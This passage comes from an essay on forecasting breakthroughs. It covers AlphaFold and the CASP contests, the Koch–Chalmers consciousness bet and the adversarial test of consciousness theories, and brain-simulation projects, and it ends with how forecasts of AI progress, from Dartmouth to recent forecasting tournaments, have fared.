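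AlphaFold, from Google's sister company DeepMind, won in 2018 by an unusually wide margin, though it had the best model for only about a third of the targets. Its successor, AlphaFold 2, did so well in 2020 that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the team was either close to solving the folding problem or had "cheated somehow". Lupas's group could check for cheating with a protein from a heat-loving microbe, because nobody knew its structure and DeepMind could not have copied it. The group had X-ray measurements of the protein but had failed for almost a decade to work out the structure. It did so readily when it started from AlphaFold 2's model.

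### Could anyone have extrapolated the jump?

Experts' expectations rose and fell with the latest results. In the early 1950s, Linus Pauling's models of the regular parts of proteins raised hopes for simple geometric rules, but those hopes faded when the first complete structures turned out to be highly irregular. After the 1996 contest, an organizer told *The New York Times* that the predictions were encouraging but "still a very long way from anything that could be useful". During the standstill, some specialists wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem. None of these comments said when a solution would come, so they can't be scored as forecasts, but Lupas and colleagues write that no one was prepared for the results of 2020.

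The scores supported two conflicting forecasts. Extending the flat trend from 2004 to 2016 would have predicted about 40 on hard targets in 2020, less than half of AlphaFold 2's typical score. Repeating only the latest gain, from about 40 to just over 60, would have predicted about 80. That would have been close, but two points are weak evidence of a trend, and the previous twenty years had given forecasters several reasons to distrust a single good result.

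Davidson's base-rate formula would not have helped either. Counting from Anfinsen's Nobel Prize in 1972, with a 1 in 100 chance of success in the first year, the formula gives about a 1.4% chance of success in the two years after 2018. One early success doesn't refute a low probability, but the partial progress of 2018 was a better sign that success was near.

A forecaster who knew why the 2018 scores had risen would have been justified in giving them more weight. Since around 2010 researchers had been getting much better at inferring which amino acids touch each other, and in 2017 they showed that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data, could turn such inferences into distances. The 2018 score was the first sign in the contest of what this method could do. That was a good reason to expect more progress by 2020, though probably not so much at once.

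### What AlphaFold 2 gets from a protein's relatives

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related sequences from other organisms and lining them up with the target protein's sequence. If two amino acids far apart on the chain touch when the protein folds, a mutation in one may spoil the fit unless a mutation in the other restores it. The two positions therefore tend to change together over millions of years, and this correlation is a clue that they are close together in the folded protein.

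Biologists had tried to use such clues since CASP began, but a correlation can also arise indirectly. If amino acid A touches B and B touches C, A and C may change together without touching. The methods introduced around 2010 separate direct from indirect links by fitting all the pairs at once.

In 2018 AlphaFold used a neural network to estimate distances between amino acids, then searched separately for a shape that matched them. AlphaFold 2 combined these steps into one system, so training could use errors in the final shape to adjust every earlier stage. One part of the network repeatedly revises the weight it gives each related sequence and its estimates of the distances between amino acids. Another part turns the result into positions in space. DeepMind trained the system on structures that experimenters had deposited in a public archive over decades. The program can also use the known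 structure of a related protein as a template.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from evolutionary records and the results of past experiments. Ribonuclease folded in Anfinsen's test tube without either. The network's successive revisions are steps in a calculation, and its training did not require them to resemble the shapes a real chain passes through. Its training examples were finished structures, which do not show which part formed first or how long folding took.

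Later results suggest that accurate prediction depends heavily on records of known sequences and structures. Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that general-purpose AI coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search databases of these records, but much less accurately when they could not. Programs built on AlphaFold also have trouble predicting how an antibody binds to its target, probably because the two proteins did not evolve together and so their sequences lack correlated mutations.

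### Was it solved?

Moult ended the 2020 conference by saying that the structure prediction problem was solved for single protein chains. Lupas and colleagues agree for most proteins, provided that the program has access to its databases and the protein folds. Critics object that a solution should bring understanding, or that it should work from one sequence alone. Lupas and colleagues consider both objections a matter of semantics.

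They are right about structure prediction, which never required an explanation. A forecast that a program would score above 90 in CASP by 2020 would have come true however the program worked. But the wording of a forecast can determine whether it comes true. If the question had been when scientists would understand how proteins fold, the same result would have been nearly irrelevant. Lupas and colleagues call AlphaFold 2 a first step on a new path, because a protein's sequence also governs how it folds, how it moves and what it binds to.

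Anfinsen's statement of the problem was also incomplete. It assumed one working shape per sequence, as Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) point out in their overview of the 2024 contest, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. Biologists now know that many proteins have several working shapes, and that parts of others have no stable shape.

CASP effectively turned structure prediction into an engineering milestone by fixing the measure and date of each test and accepting any method. Nobody has done the same for the path a protein takes as it folds, partly because experimenters can't measure the short-lived shapes along the way as precisely as the final one.

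### The contest since 2020

Prediction scores for single proteins are probably near their maximum, since experimental structures contain errors too. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that, for each target in 2024, at least one team predicted the right fold. On 21 targets or parts of targets, no model scored 90 or higher, and 18 of these came from large proteins, with at least 500 amino acids.

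Other kinds of structure are further behind. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the protein complexes to high accuracy. For RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, the best deep-learning entries were no better than older methods, and both did badly without a similar structure to start from. Kryshtafovych and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of training data, since the public archive released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024, but they allow that RNA may be inherently harder to predict. If the shortage is the main cause, the timing of AlphaFold 2 depended heavily on decades of laboratory work that a forecaster could have counted.

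The 2024 contest also tested the folding forces indirectly. Teams had to rank drug-like molecules by how tightly they bind to a protein, which depends on much the same forces. Their best rankings put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a correlation of 0.42 with the measured order, where 1 is perfect. Giving the teams the measured structures did not improve the rankings, so poor structure prediction was not what held them back.

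Results for proteins with more than one shape were poor too. The assessors counted five of the ten targets with several distinct shapes as partial successes, and a team accurately modeled a previously unseen shape for only one target. In another test, teams had to describe the range of positions taken by a flexible link between two parts of a protein, and none of the 35 entries came close to matching both sets of measurements.

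These tests concern the shapes a protein moves between after it has been made, which are easier to check than the path by which it first folds. BioEmu, an AI model that Microsoft researchers published in 2025, also models such shapes. It estimates how much time a protein spends in each one, including partly unfolded ones, and was trained partly on more than 200 milliseconds of simulated protein motion, a very large amount for such simulations. But it produces the shapes as separate snapshots, so it doesn't show the order in which they occur or how long each change takes. A forecaster could reasonably count it as progress on understanding the forces, but only as an aid to finding the path.

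CASP (2026) acknowledged a plateau and designed its seventeenth round around the cases where prediction still fails. In its call for targets, CASP told experimenters that a structure is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, can model it well. The conference opened in Rome on November 30, 2026. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes, by running several prediction programs and selecting among their models. Because these are rankings, the best team in a category may still have made poor predictions. The new scores will also be difficult to compare with those from earlier rounds, since the organizers chose harder targets.

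### Prediction without understanding

In *The Prediction Revolution*, published in December 2026, the science journalist Grace Huckins treats cases like this as part of a wider change. According to the book's description on The Living Library, prediction and understanding advanced together for centuries, but AI now lets scientists predict things without understanding them.

Good predictions have come without an explanation before. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* gives the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well for a thousand years by adding circles to circles. The article argues that Newton's theory was hardly more accurate, but that it explained every orbit, falling apples and the tides with a single law. (Much of the gain in accuracy had come earlier, from Kepler.) The explanation came some fifteen centuries after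 good predictions of the planets, so a forecaster has little reason to assume that an explanation will soon follow good predictions.

Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, worries that in some cases understanding may never follow. He expects computers will probably soon find solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He finds this unacceptable, because the aim of physics is to understand everything from first principles, and calls it the "dystopia of future science". But he also thinks new tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into pieces people can follow. His remarks appeared in an excerpt from Huckins's book that *MIT Technology Review* published on November 30, 2026. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarizes the excerpt.

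Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* describes an AI model that found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors, though nobody understands why the design works. Lupas and colleagues suspect something similar of protein structures, and ask whether the problem was too hard for people to solve unaided. Fifty years of failure give this suspicion some support. However, people found the clue in correlated mutations and worked out how to separate direct from indirect links, so it is hard to say how much of AlphaFold 2's success was beyond human ability.

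The philosopher Chirimuuta argues in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* that models that predict the brain more accurately give scientists less understanding of it. If this held for proteins, more accurate programs would take biologists further from an explanation of folding. The 2024 contest offers a little evidence against that, because the most successful methods for antibody complexes and RNA combined deep learning with older methods based on physics. But a program that includes physics can still be too complicated to explain anything.

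Been Kim of Google DeepMind tried to pass a machine's knowledge to people by giving chess grandmasters puzzles chosen to illustrate ideas used by AlphaZero, the company's chess program. The puzzles came without verbal explanations. The grandmasters' results improved, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas, but it was hard to tell how completely. As Newsroom America notes, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would want to explain their methods to one another.

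Kim's method could still help with resolution criteria. AlphaFold 2 made dozens of successful predictions about new cases in 2020 without explaining how proteins fold, so such predictions aren't enough to show that somebody has explained something, even if they seem objective. A stricter criterion would test people's understanding. For the folding path, biologists might have to predict which of several mutations will slow a protein's folding, and explain why, without running a model and before anyone does the experiment.

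## Consciousness and how the brain works

Experts disagree about what an explanation of consciousness would contain. Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as the feeling of pain or the look of something red. Some researchers would be satisfied to know which brain activity accompanies each experience, while others think this would leave the main question unanswered. Biologists, by contrast, can at least say that an explanation of protein folding would contain the intermediate shapes, their order and their timing.

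### A case of wine

In June 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of fine wine that somebody would find a specific signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years.

Since the mid-1980s Koch had worked with Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. They set aside the question of what causes consciousness and looked for its neural correlates, the smallest set of brain events sufficient for a particular experience. An early candidate was neurons firing in step about 40 times a second. Crick was even more optimistic than Koch. According to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), a 1996 description of binocular rivalry excited him so much that he predicted success by the end of the century. In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different picture, and people are aware of first one and then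 the other, although the light reaching their eyes stays the same.

Koch and Chalmers later forgot the exact terms of their bet. As New Scientist (2018) reports, the journalist Per Snaprud had interviewed Chalmers a few hours after the bet and still had the cassette. On it, Chalmers described the signature as a small set of neurons that share a short list of intrinsic properties, probably fewer than ten. Such a property might be a neuron's firing pattern or the activity of certain genes.

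By 2018 this wording was a problem for Koch, because he had come to support a theory that ties consciousness to how a network is connected. He proposed that the connections in a "hot zone" at the back of the brain should count. Chalmers replied that these were properties of a network, not of particular neurons, and Koch admitted that neurons with a special "magical" ingredient were unlikely to exist. The bet described the kind of answer that had seemed likely in 1998, so Koch might have lost even if he had been right about the hot zone. Someone who had bet that a life-force would be discovered would have had the same problem.

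The two men settled the bet themselves, on stage at New York University in June 2023. Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* reports that they agreed the evidence had to be "clear", and that Chalmers said things were not clear. Koch conceded and fetched the wine. This test was looser than the one on the cassette, but Koch lost under both. If one theory had been well ahead of its rivals, the two men could have argued about whether the evidence was clear enough.

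The New York Times (2023) reported that Koch then offered a new double-or-nothing bet that a brain marker of consciousness would be found by 2048. Chalmers accepted, saying that he hoped to lose but suspected he would win. A base rate supports Chalmers. If the search began in 1985, it had gone 38 years without success by 2023. Davidson's formula then gives a 15% chance of success by 2048 if the chance in the first year was 1 in 100, and 7% if it was 1 in 300. An even bet makes sense for Koch only if he has good reason to think the chance is above 50%.

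Practical work has gone better than the search for a signature of consciousness. Researchers have used brain scans to detect signs of consciousness in some patients diagnosed as vegetative, and brain waves to tell when people under anesthesia lose consciousness. In 2018 Koch hoped to have a "consciousness-o-meter" by 2028. It would send magnetic pulses into the brain to find out whether brain-damaged patients who cannot communicate are conscious. That forecast concerns an engineering milestone, and doctors could find such a device useful without knowing why its readings correlate with experience.

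### Why nobody bet on the explanation

Researchers can look for a neural correlate by asking people what they see while recording their brain activity. The results may be ambiguous, but both sides know what kind of measurement matters. Chalmers used the name "hard problem" for the separate question of why any physical process should come with experience at all. If a certain pattern of activity occurred whenever people reported seeing red, and at no other time, Koch would win his bet. One could still ask why that pattern feels like anything, and further recordings would not help, because they would only confirm that the pattern and the experience occur together.

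Koch's favored theory, integrated information theory (IIT), offers an answer to the hard problem. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who devised it, identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, which he measures by a number called phi. In 2015 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that, by this definition, a compact disc player running error-correction codes could be far more conscious than a person. Critics may take this as a refutation, but supporters can accept it. They can't settle the disagreement by measurement, because nobody knows how to check whether a disc player has experiences.

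Chalmers told New Scientist that he hoped for a fundamental theory as definitive and widely accepted as those in physics, and guessed that it would take 100 or 200 years. He also thought that consciousness might be a basic feature of the world that has no explanation. In that case the question would never resolve, however much scientists learned. People could still bet on acceptance, such as whether most specialists will endorse a single theory by 2100.

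In 2002 the science writer John Horgan, who later reported the settlement of Koch's bet for Scientific American, bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that by 2020 nobody would have won a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of all the forces of nature. *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020) lists this among the wagers that the Long Now Foundation adjudicates, with the winnings going to charity. Horgan won when the last physics prize before the deadline went to work in cosmology and astronomy, as he announced in *String Theory Does Not Win a Nobel, and I Win a Bet*.

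One advantage of letting the Nobel committee decide the bet was that nobody could dispute who had won. But for Kaku to win, physicists had to find a theory, experimenters had to confirm it and the committee had to honor it, all within eighteen years. Peter Higgs predicted a new particle in 1964 and received the prize in 2013, a year after experimenters reported finding it. Kaku could therefore have lost even if somebody had published the correct theory in 2003. The result shows that physicists had no confirmed unified theory by 2020, but it is weak evidence of how close they were.

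Optimists have also lost bets with looser criteria. Physics World's *Michio Kaku loses superstring Nobel bet* describes how twenty physicists bet in 2000 that experimenters would detect supersymmetry, a proposed family of partners for the known particles, within ten years. They needed only a detection, not a prize, and still lost. However, these three bets are too few to establish a base rate, and they became known partly because they were colorful.

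### Two theories, one experiment

On the evening Koch conceded, researchers presented the first results of an experiment testing IIT against its best-known rival. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the full results. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed in advance which results would count against each. Researchers who favored neither theory collected and analyzed the data.

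Global neuronal workspace theory, IIT's rival, holds that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. Its supporters think the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central role in this. Supporters of IIT expect the activity that matters for consciousness to be at the back, where they think the connections give the highest phi.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forward. Participants pressed a button when they saw particular targets, such as one specific face, but in each block of trials half of the pictures had nothing to do with the task. This helped the researchers separate the brain activity involved in seeing from that involved in carrying out instructions. They measured blood flow in the brains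 of 120 participants and the magnetic fields produced by the brains of 102 others. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which regions carry information about the picture? | The back is enough, and the front adds nothing | The prefrontal cortex must carry it | Both distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly registered which way a face was turned |
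| What happens while the picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The front responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Some sites at the back stayed active, while the front responded only when the picture appeared |
| Which regions work in step? | Areas within the back, throughout the experience | The front and areas specialized for faces or objects, briefly | The planned measure found neither pattern |

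In the electrode recordings, a computer program could tell faces from objects more than 95% of the time using activity from the back of the brain and about 70% of the time using activity from the front, compared with 50% for guessing. IIT passed the test of lasting activity, but only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. Information there about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although people presumably went on seeing it.

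The result most damaging to workspace theory came from electrodes at the front of the brain. Of 655 there, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none also responded in the predicted way when it disappeared. A person's experience plainly changes when a face gives way to a blank screen, and the theory requires the brain to broadcast that change. The electrodes were evidently sensitive enough, and a few in visual areas did show both responses.

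IIT did worst on the third question. Its supporters hold that lasting connections within the back of the brain determine what a person experiences, and the researchers did not find the predicted pattern. They may have missed it, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas needed for this test. Using a second measure that they had not planned to use, they also found brief links between the front and the specialized areas, as workspace theory predicts. Evidence from a measure chosen afterwards is weaker, which is why the two sides had fixed their criteria beforehand.

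One objection is that participants consciously saw all the pictures, so the recordings may show how the brain processes a picture, not what makes a person conscious of it. Ferrante and colleagues reply that they were trying to refute the theories, not to find the correlate of consciousness. If a theory requires a certain response whenever experience changes, not finding that response counts against the theory, even though finding it would prove little. The reply is sound, but it means the experiment could do more to weaken either theory than to establish one.

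### No verdict

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. They had set pass and fail rules for each prediction, but they say the field still needs a formal way to combine results of different importance from different instruments. Forecasters could face the same difficulty, because several precise criteria don't resolve a question without a rule for combining them.

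The theories' supporters did not change their minds either. At the 2023 event Stanislas Dehaene, a leading advocate of workspace theory, said he was quite happy with the results. Melanie Boly, speaking for IIT, thought the results overall confirmed its predictions. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who was not defending either theory, concluded that neither was sufficient as it stood.

Both camps can hold their positions because the experiment tested where and when each theory expects brain activity, but not the central ideas, phi and the broadcasting of information, which are difficult to measure directly. A supporter can therefore give up a claim about the prefrontal cortex and keep the theory. Other theories also share these predictions. Some expect the front of the brain to supply the content of experience, and several expect the back to do so. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in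 *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, argue that such an experiment therefore tests a type of prediction, and can separate theories only where they predict opposite results. Seth and a co-author listed 22 biological theories of consciousness in 2022, and a broader count in 2024 found more than 200, according to PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*.

In September 2023, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling IIT pseudoscience. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) reports that the signatories worried about the theory's influence on medical and ethical decisions, while their critics, some of whom also reject IIT, worried that the accusation would damage the whole field. In *Nature Neuroscience*, *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025) argued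 on behalf of a group of critics that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in the same journal, examined the charge critically and tried to draw constructive lessons. IIT's core claims could be untestable even though the theory had just failed a test, because the failed prediction was about the brain and not about IIT's definition of consciousness, which implies that disc players can be conscious.

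*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests planned in monkeys and mice. Koch and Tononi are among its authors. Experimenters can record single neurons much more freely in animals than in humans, but mice can't describe what they see.

Some specialists have lost patience with theories of this kind. In October 2026 Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, president-elect of the field's main scientific society, argued in the journal *Neuron* that grand theories of consciousness have not proved their worth (discussed in Highfield 2026, *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*). The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) also describes the field as at an impasse, and attributes this to the assumption that waking life is a stream of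 conscious representations. If that is right, researchers have spent decades looking for correlates of something they had described wrongly, and those decades are a poor guide to how long the right search will take.

### A simulated brain by 2019

Forecasts about how the brain works should be easier to score than forecasts about conscious experience. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, told a TED audience in 2009 that researchers could simulate a human brain within ten years. The forecast failed. Nobody had simulated one by 2019, and nobody has since.

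Markram's project failed despite being well funded. It grew into the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European effort with a budget of about a billion euros. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, recounts how neuroscientists protested against its management in open letters. Markram lost the leadership in 2015, and the project turned partly to building databases and software for other researchers. Reviewers of a recent paper from the collaboration called the results solid but thought a much smaller part of the model would probably have produced them.

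Mineault, a neuroscientist, blames both poor leadership of more than 100 institutions and the decision to concentrate on computing. The focus on computing probably matters more for forecasters. A detailed simulation needs measurements of what happens inside and between neurons, but many of the instruments for making them did not exist, and the project never planned to take the measurements itself. Better managers could have prevented the revolt, but researchers would still have had to guess most of the numbers in the model.

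A working simulation of the brain might not have explained much, either. The neuroscientist Matteo Carandini argued in 2014 that putting every subcellular detail into a simulation of a vast circuit was unlikely to reveal what the circuit computes. The simulation would have been an engineering milestone, but its builders could have understood the brain no better than before.

### Which forecasts of 2014 held up

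Carandini's essay appeared in *The Future of the Brain*, a collection edited by Gary Marcus and Jeremy Freeman in which leading researchers described where their field was going. The book invited readers to check its claims a decade later, and Mineault did so in August 2026.

Forecasts about mapping the brain did best. Researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle planned to catalogue the brain's cell types, the connections between its areas and the responses of its neurons to sights and sounds. They did so, and the data are free online. Mineault concludes that a detailed plan with a budget and an organization behind it can generally achieve its goals. The Human Brain Project also had a large budget and an organization, so these are not enough. The Allen Institute had the advantage of promising measurements, which its staff could count. Its researchers were also describing work they were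 about to do, so their plan was closer to a construction schedule than to a forecast of a discovery.

New tools also arrived. Authors who described a desirable ability, such as tracing densely packed neurons, were often right that someone would achieve it, even when their own method did not work. This is what we would expect from Drexler's argument about engineering.

Treatments have lagged behind, and Mineault writes that turning neuroscience into medicine is still hard. Twelve years is a short test, though, since imatinib took 41 years to go from the first observation to approval. None of the six general lessons that open his review concerns an explanation of how the brain does something. The hope in 2014 was that maps and tools would lead to an understanding of the brain, and a forecaster could easily mistake the good record on maps and tools for a good record on understanding.

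Koch judged somebody else's project well. He and Marcus wrote an afterword in which a time traveler from 2064 reports that the early brain simulations proved inaccurate and that public support collapsed for part of the 2020s. They were right about the disappointment, but the backlash came years earlier than they imagined.

### What 302 neurons did and did not explain

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the best test of how much a complete map of neural connections explains. It has 302 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. In 1986 biologists in Cambridge, England, published a nearly complete diagram of its connections, traced through thousands of electron microscope images.

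The diagram helped to explain particular reflexes, such as how a worm backs away when something touches its head. Biologists looked up which cells the touch-sensitive neurons connect to, killed those cells with a laser and checked whether the worm still backed away. In this way they identified the small circuit responsible.

The diagram did not explain how the whole nervous system produces the worm's behavior. It showed which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. It also left out chemical signals that travel between neurons with no direct connection and can change what a circuit does. (Engineers already know the strength of every connection in an artificial neural network, so they have more to start from.) In a note on brain mapping, Downes reports that up to 40% of the connections varied even between genetically identical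 worms, so much of any one diagram may be detail that another worm does without.

Larger brain maps are on the way. *Building Brains on a Computer*, from Asimov Press, describes a report that estimated mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing. The article's author once found brain emulation absurd but now thinks recent advances have provided a way to make the necessary map. Researchers are also turning existing maps, such as the fruit fly's, into models that can predict the activity of neurons. In *What I built, what shifted my priors, and why I'm optimistic*, Kording considers this a real advance but not yet the simulation of a nervous system in the full biological sense.

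Whether such models will bring understanding depends partly on what "understanding" means. Nautilus' *Neuroscience's Existential Crisis* reports that the Harvard neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman, a leader in brain mapping, answered "No" when a colleague asked whether we will ever have a holistic understanding of the brain. More recently, Jain and Lichtman's *From Pixels to Minds* proposed that AI could help create a new definition of understanding the brain, based on function. Neuroscientists have not agreed on a definition, and The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they are divided over whether large AI models that predict the brain's responses will help them learn how it works. Forecasters could therefore agree about how good such models will be in 2040 and still give very different dates for when scientists will understand the brain.

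## Artificial intelligence without a theory of intelligence

The founders of artificial intelligence planned to build thinking machines by first describing thought precisely, so they expected to need something close to an explanation of how the mind works. Seventy years later, machines do much of what the founders hoped for, but there is still no agreed theory of intelligence.

### Two months at Dartmouth

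In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence "can in principle be so precisely described" that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves.

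The four proposers expected only "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems, though people sometimes describe the proposal as a promise to build AI in one summer. Even that advance was too much to expect from twenty man-months of work. The summer gave the field its name. The best program discussed there was the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in elementary logic, but Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had largely designed it before they arrived.

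The proposers also misjudged the obstacles. They conceded that computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many functions of the brain, but they thought the main difficulty was writing programs that made full use of the machines they had. The IBM 701, which one of them had helped design, did about 16,000 additions a second. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) estimates that the brain does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, about sixty billion times as many. The proposal also listed networks of artificial neurons as a topic that needed more theoretical work. These networks, the basis of today's systems, improved mainly through more computing power, more data and better training methods.

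The project was more like fusion research in the 1950s and the war on cancer than like Kahneman's textbook. A forecaster in 1955 could have classed it with the textbook because both had a team and a schedule, but Kahneman's team at least knew what chapters a textbook needs. In AI, fusion and cancer research, talented people who had succeeded at related work took on a goal whose underlying science was missing. A forecaster using that comparison would have correctly expected decades of delay, but would probably also have concluded, wrongly for AI, that the science had to come before the machine, as aerodynamics did for powered flight.

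### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, taken from a collection of 257 statements about AI made since 1950. They reduced each prediction to a single date, using the midpoint of any range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and seven dates fell after 2100. Just over a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The data did not support the joke that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

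Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like 15 predictions that had already failed, but neither comparison has held up.

The first rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. As a result, at least five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were counted as experts for one prediction and non-experts for another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) added a warning to their paper in 2017.

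When Armstrong regrouped the predictions by field, researchers working specifically on general AI put its arrival 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The research group AI Impacts cleaned the data, partly by removing duplicates and survey summaries, which left 65 predictions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a median date, for predictions made since 2000, of 2033 for general-AI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. This difference doesn't show which group is better informed, since people may go into general AI because they expect it soon. Surveys also gave dates about ten years later than public statements by similar people, probably because people with exciting views are more likely to publish them.

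AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a different flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. A prediction made in 1990 for 2040 can't have failed yet, so the failed ones are disproportionately short-term. Their resemblance to the full set is therefore no evidence that recent predictions will fail too.

The predicted dates remain widely spread after both corrections. The median date in the original data was 2030, which seems much less far-fetched now than it did in 2012. But because the dates were scattered over a century, an accurate median would have little to do with the forecasters' skill.

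### How error became predictable

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress by grind, meaning hard work and money, from progress that depends on an insight. They thought people predict grind fairly well and insight very badly. As an example of an insight whose timing is hard to predict, they gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. They also criticized forecasters who assumed without argument that AI needed only faster computers.

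Large language models turned much of AI research into laborious, routine work. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next fragment of a text, called a token. Training gradually adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the prediction error. Nobody has to write down rules of grammar or reasoning. The error falls smoothly as developers add parameters, text and computing power.

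In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to the results:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Here *L* is the average error per token, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the estimated error that no amount of training would remove, because text is partly unpredictable.

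DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its second term is 0.052 and its third is 0.251, which gives an error of about 1.99, so most of the avoidable error came from too little text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens needs only slightly more computing power, since the computation needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. Its second and third terms are 0.083 and 0.163, and its error is about 1.94, so the avoidable part falls by nearly a fifth. The team built this model, called Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests at a quarter of the size.

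The formula doesn't explain why the exponents are 0.34 and 0.28. The researchers measured them, much as fusion engineers measure how well a plasma holds its heat without knowing exactly why. The formula also doesn't predict which skills a model will have at an error of 1.94.

Guesses about skills have therefore been much less reliable than forecasts of error. Erdil quotes an influential 2013 study of automation by Frey and Osborne, who assumed that computers could do only tasks for which a programmer had written rules covering every contingency. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do left out answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics, the abilities that stood out by 2025. Erdil concludes that extrapolation works for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level but fails badly for tasks it can't yet do at all.

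### Forecasters who expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting political events). *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how they did on four AI tests. On average, the specialists had given a probability of 24.6% to the results that AI went on to achieve, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The superforecasters gave only 2.3% to the gold-medal performance that AI systems reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. They weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since their median forecast for carbon capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount.

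In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored more recent forecasts in October. Several came from a standing panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
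| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
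| AI solves an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

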